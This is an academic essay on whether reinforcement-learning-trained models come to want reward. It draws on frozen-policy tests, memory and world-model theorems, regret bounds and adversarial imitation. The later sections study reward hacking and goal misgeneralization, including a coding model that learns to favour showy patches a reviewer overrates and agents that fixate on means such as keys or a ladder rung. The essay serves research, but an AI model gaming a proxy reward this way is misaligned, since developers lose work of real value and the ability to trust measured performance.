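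Whether the information and use claims are true depends on what we compare. If we compare the model at different stages of training, both are true, because the number differs with recent rewards and the difference changes the output. In this sense, they would be true of anything that training adjusts. If we instead compare what one frozen policy does under different rewards, both claims are false of a. Both would be true of a policy that met Dretske's or Millikan's conditions for the current reward with its weights fixed. The goal claim could still be false, just as a beaver may dive at a splash without expecting the dive to bring safety.

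David Papineau's theory seems to offer a more direct way to identify goals, because it starts with desires. On his account, a desire's content is the effect for which selection favoured it, and desires produce action together with beliefs. The theory therefore does not help with a, which has no beliefs. For a more capable model, it is harder to dismiss the suggestion that every desire training instils is a desire for reward, since training favours whatever raises reward.

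Paul Pietroski's imaginary creatures, the kimu, show what is wrong with this view. The kimu enjoy the sight of red, so every morning they climb a hill to see it. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley and that the kimu may never have seen. Selection favoured the climbing because it avoided snorf, so Millikan's theory, which also ties content to past benefits, implies that the kimu's inner state represents a place free of snorf. Pietroski replies that if a red flag were planted among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly go to it. Millikan accepts the implication, and another philosopher, Price, defends it by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to see red.

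We can define a representation's content by its training history in this way, but then "the model represents reward" mainly describes what training selected for. It doesn't predict what the model will do when reward occurs without the things that usually accompany it, or when they occur without reward. A claim about the model's goal is about what the model expects its actions to bring about, and the flag is better evidence of that than the training history.

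### Freezing the policy and changing the reward

The corresponding test for a changing reward is to stop the weight updates, change the reward, and see whether the model's behaviour still follows it. Suppose the coding model has trained under a reviewer that gives extra reward for short patches. The researchers save the weights and measure the length of the model's patches on a few hundred tasks. The reviewer then starts to favour long patches. One copy of the model keeps training and another stays frozen. If patches grow longer only in the copy that keeps training, the update rule tracked the change in reward, as it did for a.

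If nothing in the frozen copy's input reveals the new reward, however, the copy couldn't follow the change even if it aimed only at reward. So the researchers should also run it with evidence of the change, such as a line in the project's documentation stating that the reviewer now favours long patches. A second version of the line, attributing the same preference to another team's reviewer, would check whether merely mentioning long patches makes the copy write longer ones. If patches stayed short despite evidence of the change, the result would be as ambiguous as unchanged behaviour after a devaluation. Researchers have run related tests on language models by altering what the models believe about their graders.

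Suppose instead that the frozen copy's patches grow longer when the documentation mentions its own reviewer, but not when it mentions the other team's. Then something inside the policy registers which reward applies and changes what the policy does, so the information and use claims are true even without the update rule. A policy can also track the reward through memory, as in the case of the two buttons. A frozen network that received its scores and carried out the two-trial rule in memory would stay within about 0.1 of the moving target indefinitely. Its record during training could match the single number's exactly, and only freezing would reveal the difference. But the network would still be following a fixed rule, which it could do without expecting reward. The coding model might likewise have learned to do whatever documentation describes as preferred.

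## When must a fixed policy carry information about the current reward?

A policy whose weights never change can follow a changing reward only if its input or memory varies with the reward. Several theorems published since 2025 make this precise. They assume that a policy performs nearly as well as possible and derive something the policy must contain, which ordinary regret bounds cannot do.

### Adapting by memory

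A recurrent network has a memory, a set of numbers that it updates at every step even when its weights are fixed. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained such networks on two-armed slot machines, then froze the weights and tested the networks on new machines. At each step the network received its previous choice and the reward that followed. In one task the arms paid with probabilities p and 1 − p, and p jumped during each 100-round episode, often in some episodes and rarely in others. The frozen network had lower regret than three standard learning rules, and it seemed to rely more on recent rewards in episodes where p jumped often. In simpler slot-machine tasks, a network that did not receive the reward as input performed at chance.

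The update rule adapts by changing the weights over thousands of episodes, while the trained network adapts by changing its memory over a few rounds.

A fixed policy can adapt with a much simpler mechanism than this. Suppose one of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and they swap every 50 rounds. The policy repeats its last pull if that pull was rewarded and switches levers if it wasn't. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever once, switches, and is rewarded in each of the next 49 rounds, so it earns 98% of the available reward. A policy that always pulled the same lever would earn 50%.

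The rule needs to remember only its last pull and whether that pull was rewarded. "Left, rewarded" and "right, unrewarded" both indicate that the left lever is live, and the other two combinations indicate the right lever. Reading the memory before a pull therefore identifies the live lever 98% of the time, so the information claim is true. The use claim is also true, because changing "rewarded" to "unrewarded" in the memory changes the next pull. Neither claim was true of the single number that lagged behind its target, once its weights were frozen. But the lever rule contains no expectation about what a pull will bring, and two switches and a relay could carry it out, so its success doesn't support a goal claim.

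The rule does well because the payoffs are reliable. With the two buttons from earlier, which pay with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, it would abandon the better button every time that button failed to pay. Between swaps it would earn 0.68 per press on average, compared with 0.80 for staying on the better button. A policy needs a longer record of past rewards to do well with these buttons.

### Why the memory has to differ

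*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves that some tasks cannot be done well without such a record. In the paper's set-up, an agent enters one of several environments, called domains, without being told which, and the domain stays the same for the whole episode. The agent observes the current state, receives a goal, and chooses its action based on its memory and the goal. "Memory" here covers anything the agent retains from the episode, including the current state.

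The theorem concerns pairs of domains that share a state but demand different actions there. It has three conditions:

- In each domain, every policy close enough to the best possible reaches the shared state at a particular time with probability at least ρ.
- Each domain has its own set of good actions in that state. Each good action is worth at least g more than any other action, and no action is good in both domains.
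- A single policy falls short of the best possible value by at most ε in every domain.

If the policy reaches the shared state at time t in one domain and time u in the other, and γ is the discount factor, then

separation ≥ 1 − ε/(ργᵗg) − ε/(ργᵘg)

The separation is the total variation distance between the memory's distributions in the two domains, which is the largest difference in the probability of any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

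Suppose the policy always reaches the shared state, a reward there is discounted by a factor of 0.9, a wrong action reduces the reward by 1, and the policy falls short by at most 0.09. Each fraction is then at most 0.09/0.9 = 0.1, so the separation is at least 0.8.

If the policy takes a wrong action with probability w, it loses at least 0.9w. Its total shortfall is at most 0.09, so w is at most 0.1. The policy therefore takes one of the first domain's good actions at least 90% of the time in the first domain and at most 10% of the time in the second. The observed state and the goal are the same in both domains, so only the memory can account for this gap of at least 80 percentage points, and the memory must differ between the domains by at least that much.

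This reasoning supports the claims that the policy's memory carries information and that the policy uses it. Because the memory produces the difference in actions, giving the policy memories from the other domain would change what it does. This conclusion applies to the memory as a whole, not to any particular part of it.

Networks with the same outputs can still work differently inside, but the theorem identifies a property that every network with sufficiently good outputs must have. Such a network doesn't need a goal of obtaining reward, because the lever rule produces sufficiently good outputs without one.

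### When nothing has to differ

The conditions can easily fail, as they do with the coding model's two graders. A short working patch earns full marks from both, so a model can be optimal under either grader without telling them apart. The conditions could hold if one reviewer preferred short patches and another preferred long ones.

The preference must also be worth enough compared with the model's shortfall from the best possible score. If the right length is worth 0.05 and the shortfall is 0.1, each fraction in the formula is at least 2 and the bound is useless. When the arrival times are equal, the bound is above zero only if the shortfall is less than half of ργᵗg.

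We can infer little from even a strong bound about where a language model would store the information. The model can reread the whole episode, so the transcript can serve as its memory. If the team's name appears at the top of the transcript, that memory already differs between teams, and the model doesn't need to keep a separate, lasting record of the grader in its activations.

### From changed controls to a changed reward

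The theorem's domains differ in what the agent's actions do, but they share the same utility function, which assigns a value to each change of state. The theorem therefore does not directly cover a changing reward. The following construction, which is not in the paper, extends the theorem to that case by making the payoff part of what the agent observes.

Each round begins with the same choice screen, which is the state the two domains share. After the agent pulls a lever, a result screen shows either a coin or nothing. Reaching a screen with a coin is worth 1 in both domains, but the left lever leads to the coin in one domain and the right lever does in the other. The switch in reward has therefore become a difference in what the levers do. The result is no longer visible when the choice screen reappears, so the agent has to remember it.

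The theorem doesn't apply here yet, because it compares the agent with a policy that is right from the first pull. An agent that doesn't know which domain it is in has to guess, so it loses at least 0.5 on average in one of the two domains, which is more than the theorem allows. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) analyses this kind of loss in general. Some regret is unavoidable when the history leaves the situation ambiguous and the possible situations call for conflicting actions, but ambiguity does no harm if one action suits them all. If the agent first had a practice pull that showed the result but didn't count, it could be perfect in both domains, and its memory would have to differ between them at the first real choice.

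The theorem assumes that the domain stays fixed within an episode. To cover swaps during an episode, we can treat the whole schedule of swaps as the domain and show the round number on the screen. For levers that swap every 50 rounds, the practice pull then shows which lever is right in every later round. If the swaps come at unpredictable times, each one causes another unavoidable mistake, and the bound weakens or disappears.

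Yamin and colleagues' experiment shows the same difficulty. Their agents walk down a corridor to a fork and have to reach the end of the upper or the lower arm. In half the episodes the up and down controls are reversed, and nothing in the corridor reveals this. Networks with memory reached the correct end 75% to 88% of the time. A network without memory did so 19% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, because it often dithered at the fork. The researchers then trained a probe to predict from each network's activations whether the controls were reversed. On the first arrival at the fork, the probe's accuracy was 48%, about chance, for every network. On later arrivals, it was between 97% and 100% for the networks with memory and 50% for the one without.

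This illustrates the principle but does not test the bound. A wrong first step at the fork adds two moves, which lowers the return by about 0.04 after step penalties and discounting, and the trained networks fell short of the optimum by much more than that. A policy with correct information about the controls would also never revisit the fork, so the theorem does not cover the later visits, where the separation appeared.

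### A version for average regret

The theorem also requires the policy to do well in every domain. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only low average regret. The agent bets on whether some event will follow a given series of actions. Two histories can end in the same observation even though the event has at least a 90% chance after one and at most a 10% chance after the other. If the agent's memory is the same after both, it makes the same bet and must do badly in at least one case.

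A corollary applies this to hidden regimes, meaning conditions that can change which bet is correct. If an agent loses, on average, 2% of the best achievable success rate, then two regimes that call for opposite bets with this much confidence can leave it with the same memory in at most 4.5% of the comparisons tested. If a regime is "the reviewer prefers short patches", this is about as close as published theory comes to showing that a good policy must carry information about the current reward. But the bets are about what the agent will observe, so the reviewer's preference has to affect something the agent can see.

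Nayebi also shows that two environments can call for the same bets even though their underlying probabilities differ, so the probabilities can't be inferred from correct bets, and the agent may not need to store them. Likewise, the lever rule could store only "left next", with no record of any payoff. No theorem of this kind can show that an agent registers a difference that its tasks never test.

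### Extracting a model of the environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) examines what follows when a policy succeeds at many goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, never changes. The policy receives a goal as part of its input. A goal is a series of steps, such as reaching a state, taking an action there and ending up in a particular next state, or a choice between several such series. Its depth is the number of steps.

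Suppose the policy achieves every goal of depth n or less with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. Then anyone who can put goals to the policy and watch its choices can estimate the probability P of any transition, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P at 0.8, a depth of 201 and δ at 0.1, the error is at most 0.042.

The method relies on either-or goals. For example, suppose a lever lights a lamp with probability 0.8. We ask the policy to press button A or button B and then pull the lever 100 times. If it presses A first, it succeeds if the lamp lights at most k times. If it presses B first, it succeeds if the lamp lights more than k times. The first press commits the policy to one option. When k is 79, B has a 56% chance of success and A has 44%. When k is 80, A has 54% and B has 46%. An optimal policy therefore switches from B to A at 80, and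 from this we can infer that the lamp lights about 80% of the time. A policy with δ = 0.1 must switch at the same point, because at both values of k the worse option's chance of success is less than 90% of the better one's.

In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error of the extracted probabilities fell from 0.17 to 0.03 as the agents got more training data and the goals got deeper. The method worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals. But these agents were built to plan with a learned model, so the test shows that the method can recover a model but doesn't show that other kinds of training produce one.

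*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to policies that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. Without that limit, a policy could toss a coin between A and B and still achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, but its choices would reveal nothing. The extension also covers partially observed environments, as long as the goals refer to the underlying states. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, even an optimal agent may not need to know the underlying world.

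How many steps ahead the goals lie also matters. Richens and colleagues prove that if every goal has to be met in the next state, even an optimal policy doesn't constrain what the transition probabilities could be. The agent needs to know only which action is best for each target. If all the actions had the same effect, every choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities were. The lever rule also covers only the next step, and it depends on which lever is better, not on how often either one gives a reward.

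### The goal is an input

The world-model theorem is about what goal-pursuing agents know, not what they want. Richens and colleagues compare it with two other problems. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Their theorem derives a world model from a policy and a goal, so the experimenter has to supply the goals before extracting the model. If a policy will aim for either "at most 80" or "more than 80" on request, this shows that it carries information about the lamp, but not that it prefers the lamp on or off.

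If the coding model could write patches that the reviewer would score highly or badly, depending on the request, it would have to encode something about how the reviewer scores patches. Without such a request, it might still just fix the bug.

The theorem also doesn't establish that the policy uses the model it encodes, for example to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. One could extract the same model from a table listing the correct button for every either-or goal, even though the table does no planning. The theorem's environment also has no reward. The state could include a grader's score, but if the grader can change, the state would also have to record which grader is active, or the transition probabilities would no longer be constant.

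### Telling the lever rule from a planner

Given the same two levers, a planner that seeks payoffs would use its latest result before each pull to predict each lever's payoff, then pull the lever with the higher prediction. Unless it also counted the rounds, it would make exactly the same pulls as the rule and get the same 98%. It could even store the same two facts in memory.

Changing which lever leads to the payoff would distinguish the rule from a planner. Suppose each of two levers opens one of two boxes, and one box holds a coin. While the policy watches, someone crosses the cables so that each lever opens the other box. The rule pulls the lever that paid last time and opens the empty box, while a planner that has understood the change pulls the other lever. Only the first pull after the change distinguishes them, because the rule also switches levers once it has failed.

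Neuroscientists have encountered this problem in a two-step task. The agent first chooses between two options. One leads to place A 75% of the time and place B 25% of the time, and the other reverses those odds. One place gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. Suppose the agent is rewarded after an unlikely transition. An agent following a simple habit repeats its choice because a reward followed it, but a planner switches to the option that usually leads to the place where it got the reward. When Wang and colleagues gave a frozen network this task, it switched as a planner would, although they cautioned that other interpretations were possible.

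One alternative, a rule that links the place where reward last appeared to a particular first choice, produces much the same behaviour without looking ahead. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* discusses how to rule out such strategies, but acknowledges that behaviour alone may not be enough. It suggests, among other things, occasionally reversing which choice usually leads to which place. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes an experiment that did this. With the probabilities above, an agent that knew which place was better but kept the old link after a reversal would be rewarded 30% of the time, compared with 70% for one that had noticed the reversal.

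Reversals make a purely rule-based strategy more complicated, but a network trained on enough of them could still learn the extra rules. The test is therefore more convincing when the route never appeared in training. A failure would again be ambiguous, since the policy might not have inferred the change. A success would be good evidence that the policy predicts which lever leads to the coin, but it would not show whether the policy's goal is the coin or the reward that has always come with it.

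## Do averaging results show that a model has an average goal?

A fixed policy can earn a fair amount of reward from changing graders without information about which one is active, by doing something they all score reasonably well. Static regret compares a learner with the best fixed policy, which is the one that does best on the average of the rewards. These facts alone don't show that a model trained under many graders ends up with the average of their preferences as its goal.

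### Why the best fixed policy suits the mean reward

Suppose the grader changes but the environment does not, so that an action in a given state always has the same chances of leading to each next state. A fixed policy then spends the same share of its time on each action in each state, whichever grader is active. Rivera Cardoso, Wang and Xu (2019), in *Large Scale Markov Decision Processes with Changing Rewards*, write this share as μ(s, a). The policy's long-run reward per step under the grader of period t is

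ρₜ = Σ μ(s, a) rₜ(s, a)

where the sum runs over every pair of state and action. The formula is linear in the reward, because it only multiplies the grader's scores by fixed weights and adds them up. Over T periods, the total is

ρ₁ + … + ρ_T = Σ μ(s, a) [r₁(s, a) + … + r_T(s, a)] = T × Σ μ(s, a) r̄(s, a)

where r̄ is the mean of the scores. Since T is the same for every policy, the policy with the highest total over the run is also the best policy for r̄.

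The argument fails if the environment changes along with the grader. Suppose the left-hand door always leads to whichever room the grader currently rewards, red or blue. A model that always goes left earns the full point every time. But the mean reward is half a point for either room, so under the mean reward going left is no better than going right.

For an example where the argument does hold, suppose two graders score long patches (*a*), short patches (*b*) and medium ones (*c*):

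| Action | First grader | Second grader | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| *b* | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| *c* | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

*c* has the highest mean reward, although neither grader ranks it first. If the graders alternate in blocks of 100 rounds, always choosing *c* earns 600 over 1,000 rounds, compared with 500 for always choosing *a* or always choosing *b*.

The best fixed policy depends on the schedule. If the first grader scored 70% of the rounds, *a* would average 0.7 and be the best. Policy *c* is best only if each grader scores more than 40% of the rounds, so an analyst may not know which policy to use as the comparator until training is over.

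### Beating the compromise without choosing it

Suppose one learner plays the active grader's favourite action but takes five rounds to react to each change of grader. It never plays *c*, and it loses 45 points over the nine changes, so it earns 955.

A second learner always plays the action that would have earned the most in total over all rounds so far. It starts with *a* and keeps its current action in a tie. It switches between actions for three blocks and settles on *c* during the fourth.

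| Learner | Total reward | Static regret | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays *c* | 600 | 0 | 400 |
| Plays the highest total so far | 599 | 1 | 401 |
| Switches five rounds late | 955 | −355 | 45 |

A theorem that limits static regret to √T, about 32 here, holds for all three learners, so it can't show whether a learner plays *c* always, eventually or never. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) uses the extreme case as a building block. A learner that sees each round's reward before choosing can ignore the past and play whatever is best in that round, and its static regret is then never above zero.

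An upper bound on dynamic regret is also an upper bound on static regret, because the best policy for each round earns at least as much as any fixed policy. *Dynamic Regret of Online Markov Decision Processes* (Zhao, Li and Zhou, 2022) proves bounds that hold for every sequence of comparison policies at once, including sequences chosen with full knowledge of future rewards. For tasks that end within H steps, the bound over K episodes is roughly H√(K(1 + P)), where P measures how much the comparison policy changes over the run. P is 0 for a fixed policy, which gives a bound on static regret.

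The late-switching learner therefore tracks the current reward with a loss of 45 points, and it also does at least as well as the best policy for the average reward. If the comparator revealed the learner's goal, this learner would have the goal of playing *c*, even though it never does, and also the goal of alternating between *a* and *b*. It would have another goal for every other sequence an analyst chose as the comparator.

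The comparator can even change while the learner stays the same. The update rule in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) subtracts each group's average reward, as the coding model's does, and then divides by the group's standard deviation. If the first grader doubled all its scores, the division would cancel the change and every update would be the same. But the mean scores would now be 1 for *a*, 0.5 for *b* and 0.9 for *c*, so the best fixed policy would be *a*. If the comparator were the model's goal, that goal would have changed even though every weight in the network was the same.

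The case for an average goal is better when the graders change too quickly to follow. If a coin toss picks the grader before each round and nothing reveals the result, no policy can have an expected score above 0.6, and training with small steps will tend to settle on *c*. But the trained network might simply have a habit of writing medium patches. Or it might represent both graders, give each a 50% chance of being active, and choose *c* because it has the highest expected score. Its goal would then be reward from whichever grader was active, and the average would reflect only its uncertainty. If told which grader was active, this network would switch to *a* or *b*, while one that valued the compromise for its own sake would keep choosing *c*.

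### Averages that no single policy plays

Other theorems average the policies instead of the rewards. Training produces a sequence of policies, called iterates. The last iterate is the policy at the end of training. The averaged iterate is a mixture of all the policies so far. One way to play it is to pick one of those policies at random before each episode and follow it until the episode ends.

The mixture for the late-switching learner plays *a* and *b* about half the time each. Under the mean reward it earns 0.5 per round, less than *c* earns. The learner did well because it used each policy at the right time, and the mixture doesn't preserve that timing. So the average of the policies is not necessarily a good policy for the average reward.

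Averages do better in games where both sides keep low regret. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins a point from the other player if the coins match and loses one if they differ. At equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time, and neither can gain by changing.

Suppose each player counts the other's past choices and plays the best reply to those counts, a rule known as fictitious play. While the matcher's count contains mostly heads, the matcher shows heads. The opponent's count then fills with heads, so the opponent switches to tails. Eventually the matcher's count tips towards tails and the matcher switches too. The cycle repeats, with longer and longer runs of each side. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, ran this for 20,000 steps, by which point each player had shown heads 50.25% of the time. Someone who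 knew only this percentage could win just 0.005 points per round on average by always making the better choice. But at each step, each player's policy was to show one particular side, and someone who knew the policy could win every round.

The average does well because payoffs here are linear too. A choice earns the same total against the opponent's history as against the opponent's average policy over the same number of rounds. If a player has low regret, no fixed choice would have done much better against that history, so the opponent's average is hard to exploit. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) states that in zero-sum games, the players' possible gains from departing from the averages add up to exactly their total regret divided by the number of rounds. It also notes that the last iterate, which is what the players actually use,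 need not converge when the average does.

Garrido-Merchán also trained two policies against each other at rock-paper-scissors with a standard low-regret rule. Both started close to the equilibrium of playing each move a third of the time. After 2,000 steps they had moved further away from it, and one player's probability of choosing rock had fallen from 0.4 to 0.138. The policies' averages still converge under this rule. Someone who logged only the win rate against the current opponent would see a flat line and might conclude that training had finished, even though the policies were still changing.

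Developers usually release one network, not thousands of saved ones to choose from at random. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) explains that a single policy can in principle match the mixture's value. But the conversion must account for how often each past policy reaches each state. Suppose one policy enters a room in 90% of episodes and presses a red button there, while another enters it in 10% of episodes and presses a blue one. In an equal mixture, 90% of the presses in that room are red, whereas averaging the two policies' probabilities would give 50%.

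Ordinary training doesn't perform this conversion, though some methods are designed to. Neural fictitious self-play trains a second network to imitate the learner's past choices, and according to Garrido-Merchán the whole guarantee depends on that network. Cai and colleagues give a procedure that turns converging averages into converging last iterates for certain games. Without such a step, the theorem is about a policy that no network in the training run plays, so it can hardly describe the released network's goals.

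### When the reward is a classifier in training

In adversarial imitation learning, the reward changes because the policy changes. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, start with recordings of an expert and no reward. They train a classifier to distinguish the expert's actions from the policy's, and reward the policy for actions that the classifier classifies as the expert's. They then train the classifier on the policy's new behaviour, and continue alternating between training the policy and training the classifier.

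Suppose there is only one state, and the expert chooses action *x* 80% of the time and *y* 20% of the time. If the policy chooses *x* with probability q, an ideal classifier that sees equal numbers of examples from each will give *x* a probability of 0.8/(0.8 + q) of being the expert's. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) gives −ln(1 − D) as one possible reward, where D is the classifier's probability. The rewards are then:

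| How often the policy chooses *x* | D for *x* | D for *y* | Reward for *x* | Reward for *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| 95% | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 1.61 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The policy earns more for whichever action, *x* or *y*, it chooses less often than the expert does. Once the policy matches the expert, both actions earn 0.69, so always choosing *x*, always choosing *y* and copying the expert are all optimal for the final reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider this kind of classifier unsuitable as a reward for this reason.

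The mean reward over training is no better as a description of what the policy learned. Suppose the policy starts by choosing *x* 50% of the time and rises steadily to 80%. *x* earns more throughout, so the best policy for the mean reward is always to choose *x*. If the policy instead starts at 95% and falls steadily to 80%, the best policy for the mean reward is always to choose *y*. Both runs end with a policy that chooses *x* 80% of the time, which is not the best policy for either mean reward.

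In longer tasks, a constant reward can still favour some policies. If the reward is 0.69 per step, a policy gets more total reward by making the episode last longer. With ln D as the reward, it would get −0.69 per step and would do best by ending the episode quickly. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) identifies such biases, which come from the reward formula and the treatment of final states, and proposes corrections.

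Real classifiers also don't settle as neatly as the ideal one. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), a paper on combining demonstrations with checkable rewards, lists several recent methods for language models that replace an answer-checking program with a classifier of this kind. In one of them, *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), a critic compares the model's answer with an expert's. Cai and colleagues warn that the critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training. When the critic had no store of old answers to train on, the policy cycled through a set of tricks that fooled the critic, much as players cycle through their moves in matching pennies.

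Bou and colleagues also use a language model as the judge. The only reward is the judge's estimate of the probability that an answer comes from a set of reference answers. On four-digit multiplication, their method reached 94.9% accuracy, compared with 93.8% for training directly on correctness. The judge's ability to distinguish reference answers from the trained model's answers fell almost to chance, but it still tended to give higher scores to answers with smaller errors.

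These two findings are compatible. If the generator is right 95% of the time, an ideal judge gives the right answer a probability of 1/1.95, or about 0.51, of being a reference, and gives a wrong answer 0, because the references contain no wrong answers. It still identifies the source of only 52.5% of answers, because most of the generator's answers are identical to the references. If the generator stopped making mistakes, neither source would contain wrong answers, and the theory would not determine how the judge scored them. A real judge might well keep scoring them low. The result that every policy is optimal therefore requires the classifier to score all actions alike, including those that neither the expert nor the policy takes.

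So what could it mean to say that such a model "learned the reward"? If "the reward" is the final output of an ideal classifier, there is nothing left to learn, because it no longer favours any action. If it means the reward that the expert was pursuing, the classifier may have learned it, depending on its design. Fu and colleagues build theirs from a score f and the policy's own probability π for the action:

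D = eᶠ / (eᶠ + π)

When the policy matches the expert in the example, f is ln 0.8 = −0.22 for *x* and ln 0.2 = −1.61 for *y*. D is 0.5 for both, but f is still higher for *x*. Under further conditions, including a predictable environment and a reward that depends only on the state, part of f matches the expert's reward up to a constant. But f is part of the classifier rather than the policy, and developers can discard the classifier after training.

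Zahavy and colleagues offer a more useful reading, in which training minimises a distance between how often the policy and the expert visit each state and take each action there. The classifier's reward gives the slope of that distance at the current policy. The slope is zero once the policy matches the expert, but policies with different visit frequencies are still further from the expert. They also prove that for some objectives of this general kind, no fixed reward has exactly the same solutions. One example is spreading visits as evenly as possible, because every fixed reward has an optimal policy that never randomises, and such a policy may be unable to spread its visits evenly.

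On this reading, the policy succeeds if it behaves like the expert, which is a claim about performance. A weighted coin that came up *x* 80% of the time would imitate the expert in the example perfectly, even though it has no goal.

A language model could have an average goal, but that goal need not involve the judge. Bou and colleagues also trained a model to write abstracts for grant proposals. When human experts saw a real abstract beside a generated one, they mistook the real abstract for the generated one 55% of the time. In the samples Bou's team inspected, the model's later reasoning worked from supposed early findings to hypotheses and considered alternative explanations. A model might reason that way whether it was trying to fool the judge or to write a good proposal. Even reasoning about how to look genuine would be ambiguous, because the prompt asked for a plausible abstract.

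## What do results about proxy rewards show?

Developers may use a judge that scores how genuine a grant proposal looks when they care more about something else, such as whether the proposal is any good. The score is a proxy because it correlates with the intended objective in training but can diverge from it. Sometimes the reward itself is the proxy, and a policy gets the maximum reward while failing to do what the developers wanted. In other cases the reward is right, but the policy follows something that only correlated with it in training. People say in both cases that the model "learned the proxy", which sounds like a finding about its goals.

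### When the reward is the proxy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define when one reward can mislead about another. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of policy π under the two rewards. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ is then an improvement by the first reward and a loss by the second.

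Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the robot gets more reward by cleaning only the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer, so the reward and the owner's values form a hackable pair. If the reward also gives 1 for the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

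This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 50% of the time. The first policy scores higher on the proxy reward, 0.6 to 0.5, but the owner prefers the second, 1.5 to 0.6. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all randomised policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't help.

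Almost every proxy is therefore hackable in this sense. But the definition requires only that a bad pair of policies exists, and training might never move from one to the other. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains how training can make that move. Goodhart's law is the observation that a good measure tends to stop being good when people make it a target.

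Their explanation relies on returns being linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. The possible frequencies form a solid with flat faces. Training moves roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the solid, this also raises the true return if the two rewards point less than 90 degrees apart. When training reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true return.

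Suppose a coding model writes three kinds of patch. The developers value a sound, plain patch at 3, a weak but showy one at 1 and a broken one at 0. The reviewer scores them 1, 2 and 0.

| Point in training | Sound | Showy | Broken | Reviewer's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| No broken patches left | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| End | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

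At first, the score rises fastest when showy patches replace broken ones, a change the developers also welcome. Once the broken patches are gone, the score can rise only if showy patches replace sound ones.

This decline is common but not inevitable. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments on small simulated tasks with randomly generated rewards, the true return rose and then fell 19.3% of the time. The decline was less likely when the proxy was closer to the true reward. They also derived a rule for stopping early, which requires an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards. The rule prevented the decline every time, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

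Both hackability and Goodhart's law compare returns, so, like regret bounds, they support only performance claims.

### Rewards that mix means with ends

A small error in the reward can produce the worst possible policy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows this with three states, which we can call a waiting room, a stepping stone and a prize. The waiting room gives a reward of 0, and an agent that tries to leave it only occasionally succeeds. The stepping stone gives a reward of −1 per step, and the agent can stay there or move on to the prize. After the prize, the agent returns to the waiting room.

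Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the chance of leaving the waiting room is 1% per step. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose a proxy reward matches the true reward except that it gives 5 for each step on the stepping stone, because getting there is progress. Under the proxy, staying on the stone earns 5 per step, while completing rounds earns about 1.03 per step. The best policy for the proxy therefore stays on the stone forever, and its true return is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

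Reward models can acquire this error from human judgements. Someone comparing two short clips of behaviour may prefer the one that ends in a more promising position, but the usual fitting method assumes that the choice reflects only the rewards within the clips. Marklund and colleagues prove that for comparisons of single steps, under certain conditions, the fitted reward equals each state's long-term value plus a constant. They also point to an agent trained on a learned reward in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which climbed a ladder it had to climb to reach a key, then stayed on the top rung. The learned reward function gave it reward for being on the ladder, so the agent could have stayed there without confusing a means with an end.

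### When the reward was right

Agents can also fixate on something that is only a means to reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to collect keys and open chests, but rewarded it only for opening chests. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

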